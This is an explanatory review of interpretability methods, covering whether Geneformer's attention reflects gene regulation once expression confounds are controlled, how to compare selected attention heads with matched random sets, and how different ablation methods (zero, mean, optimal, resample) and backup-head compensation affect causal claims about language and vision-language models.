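Kendiukhov tested the scores against experiments in which researchers had silenced one gene at a time and recorded which other genes' expression changed. The main dataset covers more than 640,000 cells from K562, a leukaemia cell line. If attention reflects regulation, the silenced gene should have higher attention scores with the genes that changed than with the rest.

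However, some genes are more likely to change whichever gene is silenced. A gene whose expression varies a lot between cells often registers as changed, while a gene that sequencing rarely detects has little chance of doing so. If the model also pays more attention to variable genes, attention will predict the results without containing any information about regulation. The gene's expression is then a confounder:

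`attention to gene B ← expression of gene B → gene B changes`

In Geneformer, a gene's expression determines its position in the input, so any effect of position on attention is also an effect of expression.

Kendiukhov mostly reports results as an *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen gene that changed has a higher score than a randomly chosen gene that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score can have an AUROC well above 0.5 even if it ranks the genes in the same order for every experiment.

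| Score for each gene | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 13 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with the silenced gene's expression | 0.70 |
| How often sequencing fails to detect the gene | 0.81 |
| Average expression | 0.84 |
| Variance of expression | 0.88 |

(The first two figures are averages over 280 silenced genes and the last three over 151.)

The last three scores don't depend on which gene was silenced, yet they outperform both scores that do. Kendiukhov had chosen layer 13 in advance, using separate data from brain cells. Choosing the best layer by cross-validation raised the AUROC for attention only to 0.743.

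### Whether attention adds anything

A weak predictor can still be useful if it adds information to a stronger one. Kendiukhov therefore fitted a logistic regression to 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and another gene. Using only the second gene's average expression, variance and detection rate, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.895 on silenced genes it had not been fitted to. Adding attention changed this by −0.0004 (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0), and adding correlation changed it by −0.002. There was also almost no benefit with more flexible models or in tests on genes absent from the fitting data.

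This test could detect a small effect. On average, silencing a gene changed about 56 of the 1,999 others. If attention scores had ranked one more of these 56 at the top each time, instead of at a typical rank, the AUROC would have risen by about 0.002, an increase that the confidence interval rules out.

But only 14 of the 280 silenced genes were transcription factors. If attention had identified one extra target for each of those 14 and nothing else, the overall gain would have been about 0.0001, too small to notice. Kendiukhov analysed the 14 separately and found the same pattern, but the sample is small. Many of the genes that change are also affected only indirectly by the silenced gene. The test is therefore strong evidence that attention adds nothing to predictions about silencing genes in general, but weaker evidence about transcription factors and their direct targets.

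### Matched genes

*Propensity matching* compares genes that changed with unchanged genes that looked equally likely to change. Kendiukhov estimated each gene's probability of changing from the same three expression measures, then matched every gene that changed with five unchanged genes of similar probability. In the matched data, the AUROC was 0.609 for attention and 0.574 for correlation. Attention therefore kept some of its ability to separate the two groups, but adding it to the expression measures still brought no improvement.

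These results are hard to reconcile. If matching had fully balanced the expression measures, those measures would have predicted nothing in the matched data, and a score with an AUROC of 0.609 should have improved on them. The matching may have left some differences in expression. The two tests may also not be directly comparable, since one averages over silenced genes and the other pools all the pairs. After matching, 26.5% of the pairs involved a gene that changed, which leaves fewer than three distinct controls per changed gene instead of five. The procedure must therefore have reused many controls.

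### Rewired networks

Kendiukhov also compared attention with TRRUST, a database of known transcription factors and their targets. A few well-studied genes appear in many of its pairs. In one dataset of immune cells, the transcription factor GATA1 accounted for 18 of the 61 known pairs. A score that is high for every pair involving GATA1 would therefore perform well even if it could not distinguish GATA1's targets from other genes.

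A *degree-preserving null network* controls for this. Researchers build it by repeatedly swapping partners between known pairs, for example turning A–X and B–Y into A–Y and B–X, until the partners are effectively random. Each gene keeps the same number of links (its *degree*). If a score recovers the rewired pairs nearly as well as the real ones, it mostly reflects which genes have many links.

In K562 cells, attention had an AUROC of 0.66 for the real pairs and about 0.63 for the rewired ones. Degree could therefore explain about 80% of attention's margin over the chance level of 0.5. The remaining difference was only just statistically significant. The preprint's main text instead emphasises a comparison of 0.76 with 0.69, but the supplement lists those figures as results for correlation scores.

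Kendiukhov argues in the post that attention may still work for some transcription factors, because 7 of the 18 tested had an AUROC reliably above chance. But in the supplement's table, 13 of the 18 have only one or two known targets in the data, so each of those 13 results depends on the rank of one or two genes.

### Why one adjustment removed 3% and another 76%

Kendiukhov next residualised the scores on expression covariates, using the cross-fitting described earlier. In layer 13, attention's AUROC for TRRUST pairs fell from 0.66 to 0.54, losing about 76% of its above-chance performance. Correlation scores lost only about 9%, falling from 0.63 to 0.62. But in another test on the same kind of cells, attention in layer 15 kept 97% of its correlation with TRRUST after adjustment, which fell from 0.363 to 0.353.

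According to the supplement, the two tests' results conflict because the tests adjusted for different things. The first adjusted for properties of individual genes, such as average expression and variance, while the second adjusted for *co-expression*, meaning how closely two genes' expression rises and falls together. Doubling a gene's expression in every cell quadruples its variance but leaves its correlations with other genes unchanged, so adjusting for co-expression can leave most of the effect of variance in place.

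This is also a problem for the preprint's title, which claims that attention captures co-expression. If co-expression were the main explanation, adjusting for it should have removed much more than 3%. Kendiukhov is more precise in the supplement, writing that attention reflects regulation to some extent but adds nothing to gene-level features when predicting the effects of silencing.

The difference in covariates is a plausible explanation, but the tests also differed in layer, statistic and gene-pair selection. Applying both adjustments to the same layer and gene pairs would show how much the covariates matter.

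The result also depends on which database attention is compared with. After the same adjustment for co-expression, attention kept 89% of its relationship with a database of shared gene functions and 72% of its relationship with KEGG, a database of biological pathways. No significant relationship remained with Reactome, another pathway database.

A covariate can also explain little of a score's overall variance but most of that score's relationship with a rare target. The expression covariates explained 3% of the variance in attention scores with linear regression and 23% with a more flexible method. TRRUST lists only 175 pairs among the 2,000 genes, so adjusting for the covariates could greatly change how those pairs rank while changing most other scores little.

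Adjusting for variance may also remove real signal. If a transcription factor is active in some cells and inactive in others, regulation will make its targets vary more between cells. In that case, variance is partly a mediator, and the 76% loss overstates how much of the signal is spurious. This objection does not affect the finding that attention adds nothing to the predictions.

### Removing the "regulatory" heads

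Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each one's attention recovered TRRUST pairs, with AUROCs from 0.34 to 0.75. He then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero and measured how well the model's attention scores still predicted the silencing results. The table shows how far the AUROC fell from its original 0.704.

| Heads removed | Fall with highest-ranked heads | Fall with random heads |
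|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Removing the highest-ranked heads produced no statistically significant fall, while removing 10 or 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But removing 50 random heads had almost no effect, so the results seem to depend on which heads were drawn. In an earlier run with three random draws, only one draw produced a significant fall. Every effect in the table is also very small.

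A more serious problem is that some of the removed heads and MLPs may come after the point where the attention scores were taken. The preprint does not specify which layer supplied the scores after ablation, but the baseline AUROC of 0.704 matches layer 13. If that is the layer, removing anything after its attention step cannot affect the result. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the AUROC exactly unchanged, while removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it by 0.005.

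It could also explain the difference between regulatory and random heads. Attention matches TRRUST best in the late layers, so many of the highest-ranked heads may come after layer 13, while about 72% of randomly chosen heads would come before it. Drawing random heads from the same layers as the selected ones would test this.

Kendiukhov checked that some of his interventions changed the model internally, since removing a head that writes nothing would reveal little. Replacing attention in high-ranked heads with equal weights shifted the model's final output 23 times as much as doing so in random heads, so the high-ranked heads were not idle. But a late head can change the final output without affecting attention in layer 13, so the check does not show that the ablations could have changed the measured result. None of the six interventions he checked set head outputs to zero.

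He suggests that the useful computation happens in the values and MLPs instead. To include the values, he scored each pair of genes by the cosine between their attention outputs. This score did much worse than raw attention, with a best AUROC of 0.587. However, it measures whether two genes receive similar information, not how much one contributes to the other. Weighted lengths or contribution weights would test the idea more closely.

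### Other cell types

In RPE1, a line of retinal cells, Kendiukhov found an AUROC of 0.748 for attention in layer 15 and 0.658 for correlation across 1,251 silenced genes. But variance alone reached 0.866, and the gene-level features together reached 0.942. Adding attention to those features raised the AUROC by 0.0001. After propensity matching, attention and correlation were almost equal, at 0.568 and 0.561. Attention seems to have done better before matching mainly because it was more closely related to the gene-level features.

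The comparison also depends on which genes are ranked. For 418 of the silenced genes, attention was 0.024 behind correlation when there were about 3,300 candidate genes, but 0.168 ahead when only the 2,000 most variable genes were included.

In K562 experiments that activated genes instead of silencing them, attention had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.65 for correlation. Tests on neurons and T cells covered only seven silenced genes each, too few to draw conclusions. The variation between settings may be evidence that the models learned more than co-expression, as Kendiukhov argues in a post, but it could also arise because attention tracks gene-level features more closely in some settings than in others.

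Pooling different kinds of cells may hide regulation that occurs in only some of them, much as averaging over positions can hide a working head. Kendiukhov therefore groups similar cells, scores each group separately and combines the results. The main text reports up to a 1.85-fold improvement on brain data, but the supplement gives the same figure for synthetic data. With Geneformer's real attention weights, the largest gain in AUROC was 0.06, and the best layer did not improve.

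### Follow-up work and language models

The study appears to have no peer-reviewed version or independent replication. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT Yields a Method* (2026) cites its findings and looks for biological structure elsewhere in the model. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) breaks the residual streams of both models into simpler features. It finds extensive information about co-expression and pathways, but little specific to the effects of particular perturbations. This supports the broader conclusion without relying on attention.

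The models may never have learned much about regulation, in which case no method could extract it. Kendiukhov's post cites work by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues in which five such models did not beat simple linear baselines at predicting the effects of perturbations. By its own account, the preprint also lacks a decisive positive control, meaning a realistic case where the same tests recover known causal regulation.

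The tests carry over to language models more readily than the numbers do. If a researcher claims that a head links pronouns to the names they refer to, a simple baseline is the average attention each name receives from all later words, regardless of the pronoun. If this baseline identifies the right name equally well, the head may just favour prominent names. For discovery scores, the equivalent test is whether adding the score improves predictions of ablation effects already based on layer, sink share and output size.

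The size of the confounding depends on facts about cells, such as the tendency of variable genes to change in many experiments, so there is no reason to expect a 76% loss in language models. Geneformer also lets tokens attend in both directions, unlike most current language models, and the study does not measure attention sinks.

In 10 of 16 comparisons in scGPT, the effects of intervening on components one at a time did not add up to the total effect, even allowing for measurement error. This may be relevant to ablation in general, but Kendiukhov notes that he has not shown the same result in language models.

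*Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* argues that biology is a good testing ground for interpretability because it provides a ground truth that language lacks. That ground truth helps test whether a model has learned something true about cells, but an attribution is a claim about the model itself. A head could be essential to Geneformer's predictions of hidden genes even if its attention is unrelated to TRRUST. Testing that would require removing the head and measuring those predictions again.

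## Comparing selected heads with matched random heads

Intervening on 100 heads at once may change a model's behaviour whichever heads they are, so researchers usually compare the selected set with random sets of heads. How much they can conclude depends on how many random sets they draw and which properties those sets share with the selected one.

### Rank p-values

Suppose a selected set scores 0.40 on some test and one random set scores 0.05. If random sets always score between 0 and 0.10, the selected set is exceptional. If they range from −0.30 to 0.80, it is ordinary. One random set cannot distinguish the two cases, but many can. The *rank p-value* is

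$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

where $R$ is the number of random sets and $b$ is how many of them score at least as high as the selected set. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the selected set itself. If the selection is no better than a random draw, the selected set is equally likely to take any of the $R+1$ ranks.

With $R$ random sets, the p-value can never be lower than $1/(R+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 sets and 0.004 for 250. With a single random set the minimum is 0.5, so even a large difference between the selected and random sets provides no statistical evidence by this method. Testing several selections requires more random sets. With 12 selections, the Holm correction for multiple tests requires the smallest p-value to be 0.05/12 or less, which takes at least 239 random sets.

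The rank p-value accounts only for variation in the choice of heads and treats the test questions as fixed. A selected set could beat every random set on 400 questions and do much worse on another 400, so researchers also need a confidence interval over questions.

### What to match

A layer-matched random set has the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, but excludes the selected heads. This extends the matching described earlier from pairs of heads to whole sets. It can be impossible to build such a set if the selection is concentrated in a few layers. For example, if 17 of the 32 heads in a layer are selected, the random set needs 17 others from that layer, but only 15 remain.

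Researchers can also match on *attention mass*, the total attention a head gives to a group of tokens. For example, they might compare each selected head with a random one from the same layer and the same fifth when heads are ranked by attention to an image. This answers a narrower question, because a head has to attend to an image to use it. If the selected heads do no better than attention-matched ones, they may still matter, but the discovery score provides little information beyond attention mass.

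### Gaze heads and visual retrieval heads

A vision-language model divides an image into patches and processes them as *image tokens* alongside the text. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads that attend to the part of an image the model is describing. They showed six-panel comic strips to Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads in 36 layers, and asked about each panel in turn. They scored each head by its average attention from the last token of the prompt to the panel they were asking about.

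They then forced the 100 highest-scoring heads to attend to a chosen panel, by adding a very large number to the match scores of that panel's tokens and subtracting it from those of the other panels. A second AI model, which had to pick which of the six panels the answer described, picked the chosen one 83.1% of the time. With 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35, the figure was 14.6%, close to the chance level of 16.7%. Steering all 1,152 heads made the output incoherent.

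The figure for random heads depends on which heads they are drawn from. It rose to 38.6% when Gandikota and Bau drew them from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores. In InternVL3.5-8B, steering 25 random heads worked better than steering 25 gaze heads (29.7% and 14.0%), although gaze heads did better when 100 or more were steered. In Qwen3-VL-8B, however, the figure for random heads stayed between about 7% and 16% as the number of heads varied from 5 to 200, which suggests that the 14.6% was not just the result of an unlucky draw.

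In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked models to give the coordinates of a box around an object described in words. They scored each head by how much attention it directed from the answer tokens to the part of the image inside the correct box. In Qwen3-VL-8B, setting the outputs of the top 20 heads to zero lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 20.4%, while doing the same to 20 random heads left it at 91.1%. The pattern held in all 11 models tested.

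The models still produced valid boxes, but in the wrong places. Removing the same heads also lowered accuracy on questions about attributes, counting and spatial relations. All these tasks involve an image, so the results do not show whether the heads specifically retrieve visual information or do something the model also needs for text. The selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B were all in layers 17 to 23, while the random heads were apparently not restricted to those layers.

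Park and colleagues found that the selection depended on which tokens they read attention from. When they used the prompt tokens instead of the answer tokens, removing the top 20 heads lowered accuracy only to 51.1%. With 50 heads removed, the prompt-based selection lowered accuracy slightly more than the answer-based one, to 7.2% compared with 9.3%. The prompt-based score may therefore find many of the important heads but rank them lower.

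### How the score changes the selection

Kadir and Sonntag re-examined both kinds of head in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, an October 2026 preprint. They point out that each earlier study relied on a single random draw and did not try the other's test. They scored the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways, combining two kinds of question, three places to read attention from and two sets of images:

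- The question either gives a position, such as the third panel from the left, or names an object, such as a truck.
- The score reads attention from the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the generated answer.
- The images are strips of comic panels or strips of photographs.

Gaze heads are selected using position questions and the last token, while visual retrieval heads are selected using object questions and either the question's words or the answer.

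Each score selected 100 heads. When Kadir and Sonntag split the same data in half, 96 to 99 of the selected heads were the same in both halves. A median of 84 stayed the same when they changed the images, 55 when they changed the question and 49 when they changed where they read attention from. Two unrelated random sets of 100 heads would share about 9.

The last token gives unusual results, which the medians for question and attention source obscure. Changing the question left 73 to 79 of the selected heads the same when the score used attention from the question's words, but only 35 to 37 when it used attention from the last token. Selections based on the question's words and on the answer shared 70 to 79 heads, but each shared only 36 to 51 with the last-token selection.

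### Masking heads

To measure necessity, Kadir and Sonntag blocked a set of heads from attending to any image token. They asked the model which of four things a photograph showed and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They repeated this with a photograph that showed none of the four and subtracted the second fall from the first.

The steering test used four photographs arranged in a grid. The steering score is the probability of the correct answer when a set of heads is steered towards the matching photograph, minus the probability of that same answer when those heads are steered towards a wrong photograph. A score of 1 would mean complete control of the answer, and 0 would mean none.

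The table gives the results for heads selected with strips of photographs. The last column is the average steering score of 20 layer-matched random sets of heads. The average necessity scores for the random sets were all within 0.003 of zero.

| Question | Attention read from | Necessity | Steering | Steering, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token | −0.002 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Position | Question's words | 0.036 | 0.169 | −0.056 |
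| Position | Answer | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Object | Last token | −0.002 | −0.132 | 0.257 |
| Object | Question's words | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Object | Answer | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.084 |

The heads selected using object questions and the question's words had a notably high necessity score. The equivalent selection from comics scored 0.116. Kadir and Sonntag compared each selection with 250 layer-matched random sets, and the two scored 19 and 17 standard deviations above the random average, respectively. These gaps are so large mainly because masking random heads had almost no effect, so the random scores had a standard deviation of only 0.007. Masking the selected heads lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model still usually answered correctly.

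Only these two selections remained significant after the Holm correction, but they were also the only two compared with 250 random sets. The selections from position questions and from the question's words also beat all 20 of their random sets, the best result possible with 20 draws.

Subtracting the fall on the unrelated photograph does little to rule out general damage. On that photograph, the answer counted as correct had a probability of only 0.22 to begin with, about the level of guessing, so damage could hardly lower it. Kadir and Sonntag acknowledge this and ran a better test on a grid of four photographs. They hid either the relevant photograph or another one from the selected heads and compared the results, so general damage should affect both cases equally. All eight selections based on the question's words or the answer scored between 0.18 and 0.38, out of a possible 0.72. The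 four last-token selections scored 0.007 or less.

The heads that attended most to images had a necessity score of −0.002. Kadir and Sonntag conclude that heavy attention to the image does not explain the effect, but they measured attention only from the last token of the prompt, which their own results suggest is the wrong position. Masking the strongest selection at the last token alone had no effect, while masking it at the question and answer-option positions produced the full effect (0.140). Their attention-matched random sets used the same last-token measure. A better control would be the heads that attend most to images from the question's words, regardless of the question.

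The result for gaze heads is also limited to this kind of task. They might be needed to describe one panel of a comic but not to name the object in a photograph. The pattern varies between models. The strongest kind of selection had smaller effects in Qwen3-VL-4B (0.054) and Qwen2-VL-7B (0.029). In Qwen3.5-9B, a last-token selection scored 0.223 on a different set of benchmarks, about the same as the other selections.

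### Steering heads

No selection of heads steered the model significantly better than its layer-matched random sets, with p-values from 0.14 to 1. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with just one could have led to very different conclusions depending on which set was used. Neither the layers of the random heads nor their attention to images explained this variation.

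However, the wide spread also makes the test insensitive. The confidence intervals imply that the random sets for each selection had a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.3, so a selection might have to score 0.5 or more to stand out. The results differed with attention-matched random sets, where four of the 12 selections beat all 20 sets. Chance alone would produce about 0.6 such selections on average. The four share many heads, so they count as fewer than four independent findings, but they leave some doubt about whether steering is unspecific.

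The strength of the steering may be part of the problem. Kadir and Sonntag used the default from the code for gaze heads, which adds 10,000 to the match scores of the target's tokens. Because the attention weights must sum to 1, the target takes practically all of the attention that the head would otherwise give to text or the attention sink. Gandikota and Bau describe attention to text as untouched, but only its match scores are. A random head that normally writes very little then copies whatever the target contains.

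Weaker steering would preserve more of the difference between selected and random heads. Suppose a selected head gives each of four photographs 0.05 of its attention and a random head gives each 0.01, roughly in line with the measured averages. Adding 3 to the target photograph's match scores and subtracting 3 from those of the other three raises the target's share of attention to 0.55 in the selected head and 0.17 in the random one. Adding and subtracting 10 instead raises it to more than 0.99 in both.

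In a pilot with a strength of 3, the two selections with the highest necessity scores steered the model strongly, scoring 0.869 and 0.789. Both beat all five of their random sets, which averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Gaze heads selected with comics also beat all five, but those selected with photographs did not. Five random sets cannot give a p-value below 0.17, so this result needs a larger test. Even if it holds up, the selected heads may steer better only because they already attend more to images, so an intervention of the same strength affects them more. Attention-matched random sets at this strength would help test that.

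These results are hard to reconcile with the 83.1% in the original study of gaze heads. Kadir and Sonntag reproduced the original selection exactly, but those heads scored −0.003 on their steering test. Their test measured the probability of a letter in a grid of photographs, while Gandikota and Bau judged free descriptions of comics, where results from random heads seemed to vary much less. Steering many layer-matched random sets on the comics would show whether the original result was specific to gaze heads. A single random draw is less of a problem for the study of visual retrieval heads, because removing random heads had little effect in nearly every model and task tested.

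*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) suggests a narrower role for gaze heads. It divides visual processing into steps and finds different heads for each. Of the 32 heads it associates with reading the chosen part of the image, 23 are among the 100 published gaze heads, compared with 2.8 expected by chance. But the published set contains only 3 of the 18 heads involved in earlier steps, and none of the 16 "language heads". Recalculating the gaze score on the study's own images selected 6 of the 18, because some of those heads also attended to the shape the model was about to read. The gaze score therefore depends partly on whether the images separate the steps.

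### Heads that resemble brain activity

Pinier and colleagues, whose work on repetition heads came up earlier, removed random heads as a comparison to test whether heads whose output resembles human brain activity matter to performance on the same pattern-completion task. The task has eight patterns. A head's *brain score* measures whether the patterns that differ most in its output also differ most in the electrical activity of people's brains as they solved them.

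They ranked heads by this score and several others in 17 models, then removed a growing number of heads in each order. The table gives the largest extra fall in accuracy compared with removing the same number of random heads, averaged over models.

| Order of removal | Largest extra fall (percentage points) | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on the answer | 42.6 | 12.5% |
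| How well the head represents the pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |

Brain scores were therefore a poor guide to which heads the models relied on most. Without the random comparison, the scores would have seemed a better guide, because removing a quarter of a model's heads does a lot of damage whichever heads are removed.

Pinier and colleagues also studied "novelty heads", which attend to a symbol that appears only once, like the B in AAABAAA. People looked at the same symbol, and in five of the eight patterns it was the correct answer. Yet removing 30% of heads in order of novelty left accuracy about 14 points higher than removing 30% at random. The heads with the largest estimated effects on the answer also tended to attend to this symbol, so attention to it did not distinguish heads that mattered from those that didn't.

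The random controls in this study are weaker than those for the visual heads. Each model had only five random orders, and each larger random set contained the smaller ones, so an important head that came early in an order affected every later measurement. The random sets had as many heads as the selected ones but were not matched by layer, and Pinier and colleagues say that layer-matched controls would help.

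The follow-up tests on Llama 3.1 70B suggest that a head's layer could matter a great deal. Removing the 800 highest-ranked novelty heads lowered accuracy by 8 points, but removing just 130 novelty heads, chosen to be in or near the same layers as the repetition heads, lowered it by 15 points.

Repetition heads also look less important in a layer-matched comparison. Removing 130 of them caused the 5.5-point fall mentioned earlier, while removing just 25 random heads with the same distribution across layers caused an average fall of 3.8 points. The random heads did more than three times as much damage per head, although repetition heads did more damage than random heads in the main test. This does not clearly reverse the main result, because the 25 heads came only from those that matched neither the repetition nor the novelty profile, and damage may not grow in proportion to the number of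 heads removed. Repeating the main test with layer-matched sets of equal size would show how much of the original difference came from layer.

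## What ablations and input edits can confirm

Comparing selected heads with random ones does not reveal a fault in the ablation, because both sets undergo the same intervention. An ablation can remove the wrong thing, insert misleading information in its place, or do damage that the chosen measure can't detect. Other components may also compensate for the loss. Editing the input avoids some of these problems, but an edit can introduce a new cue.

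### Removing exactly one head

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, an October 2026 preprint by Juli Huang, audits head ablation in GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix to get the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each number the layer adds can depend on all 12 heads.

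To remove one head, a researcher has to set its 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication. Code that zeroes a block of 64 numbers afterwards looks almost the same, but it deletes a small part of every head's output and leaves most of the intended head in place. Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared the faulty method with the correct one on a copying task. The model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five lists shared no heads. Two unrelated rankings would have no overlap in their top five about 84% of the time, so the faulty method was little better than choosing heads at random. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001.

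A short test can catch the mistake. Huang's code checks that the ablation changes only the chosen head's numbers before the multiplication and that the model's output returns to normal afterwards.

### Measures with no room to move

Huang also tested whether the heads that mattered for copying were specific to it, using simple addition as the unrelated task. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right but none of the sums, so its accuracy on the sums could not fall. Its accuracy on copying would fall only if the damage was large enough to change the model's top choice.

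The log-probability of the correct answer avoids both problems because it can change even when the top choice does not. On the copying task it averaged −0.83 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or a typical probability of 0.44. Huang selected five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing them one at a time lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats, enough to reduce a probability of 0.44 to 0.29. A word with a probability of 0.29 can easily still be the model's top choice, so measuring accuracy could miss much of this effect.

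The average effect was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers as the selected heads. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect as the five selected heads. This is strong evidence that the five heads affect copying, but it does not show that they are induction heads. Three of them are in the first layer, so they cannot be induction heads of the usual kind, which need information from a head in an earlier layer.

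The evidence for specificity was much weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078), so the selected heads must have lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats. In a single rerun with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), but in DistilGPT2 it was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

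Addition is also a poor control for GPT-2, even with a continuous measure. The average log-probability of the correct sum was −7.44 nats, a probability of about 0.0006. The model practically never gives the correct answer, so a small change in that answer's probability is weak evidence of damage to any ability. A task the model usually, but not always, gets right would be a more informative comparison.

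### What counts as "off"

Huang tested only zero ablation, and notes that a head's output was never exactly zero during training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes zero as an arbitrary value, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check. Several other replacements are possible, and each defines the head's "off" state differently.

| Method | What replaces the head's output | What the replacement retains |
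|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Nothing |
| Mean | Its average over a set of texts | Whatever the head writes on all of them |
| Resample | Its output on another text, chosen at random | Information about the wrong text |
| Counterfactual | Its output on an edited copy of the same text | Everything the edit left alone |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm on the task | Any constant the task needs |
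| First-token attention | What it would write if it attended only to the first token | The sink's contribution |
| Uniform attention | What it would write if it attended equally to all available tokens | A blend of the current text |

Zero can be far from neutral. Suppose a component's activation is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. Later layers may treat a lower activation as a sign of falsehood, so setting it to 0 makes every statement look extremely false. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express this as a dose. For a statement and its opposite, with activations $a$ and $a'$, replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

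$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements' values, and −1 swaps in the value from the opposite statement. In the example, zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of −5 and the false one a dose of 5, so it reverses the signal in the first case and exaggerates it in the second. Mean ablation over equal numbers of true and false statements gives a dose of 0. Resampling gives 1 if the replacement comes from the same kind of statement and −1 if it comes from the opposite kind. Real pairs differ in their midpoints and contrasts, so even mean ablation gives some of them a dose far from 0.

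Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguished two ways that ablating a component can harm a model's performance. *Deletion* removes information that the model needs, while *spoofing* inserts information that misleads later components. They proposed optimal ablation to minimise spoofing. It replaces the component's output with a single constant, found by gradient descent, that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the originals.

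*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* compares the methods in GPT-2 small on *indirect object identification*, where the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of the effect of resampling and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. Optimal ablation can't do more harm than the other three, by definition, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the effect the others measure is spoofing.

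The methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which here meant changing the names in the sentence. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. This favours optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard, which depends on how well the edited sentences isolate the task. Optimal ablation can also make a head look unimportant when the model depends on it. If the head always adds a constant that the model needs, the fitted constant that replaces its output can include it.

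Mean ablation also misses the effect of a head's average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both this average and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A head that writes the same vector on every text can therefore have a large effect under zero ablation and none under mean ablation. This matters for attention sinks, because the sink's contribution to a head's output is often nearly constant. Zero ablation would correctly indicate that the model relies on the constant, but not that the head detects repeated words, for example, since a constant can't distinguish texts with repetition from texts without it.

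The choice of reference texts can also make mean ablation miss a head that detects repetition. If every reference text contains a repeated pattern, the head's average output will include its usual response to repetition, and the ablation will leave that response in place. The reference set should therefore include comparable texts without the pattern. *Thinking Sparks!* found in preliminary tests that mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. The groups may have differed mainly in their constant output, or the ablation may have preserved much of what the heads were doing.

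The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama 3.1 8B that were selected for their effect on the GSM8K maths problems. The GSM8K score fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, and general performance fell by 1.0% with both. Removing five random heads with zero ablation lowered the GSM8K score by about 6%. So the main finding does not depend on the type of ablation, at least for these heads.

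Making a head attend only to the first token is a more natural way to turn it off if it already uses that token as a sink when there is nothing to collect. The first position can attend only to itself, so in a model with a fixed start token the head's replacement output is constant. It is also close to the head's normal output when nearly all its attention goes to the sink. Researchers can do this at a single position and leave the head active at the others, which helps when a head does different things at different positions. The method is less suitable for a head that rarely attends to the first token, because the replacement would be as unusual for that head as an output of zero.

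Uniform attention differs from mean ablation, although *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) calls it that. It averages over the tokens of the current text instead of over many texts, so the head's output still carries information about which words are present. Two studies that report "mean ablation" may therefore have removed quite different things.

### How other components compensate

Even with a well-chosen replacement, an ablation measures a head's effect only after the rest of the model has responded. In the sentence about Mary and John, three *name-mover heads* in GPT-2 small help produce the answer "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowered the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, which would suggest that the heads hardly matter.

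Eight *backup heads* limited the fall in the margin by becoming more active, and their direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name-movers but froze the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by about 0.85, which was 0.57 more than in the ordinary ablation and three times as large a fall. Removing the name-movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

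Part of the compensation in such experiments comes from normalisation. The model rescales the residual stream before later components use it, so removing one large contribution makes the remaining ones count for more. This effect seems minor. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed, the backups kept about 80% of the increase in their importance. On a different task, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling.

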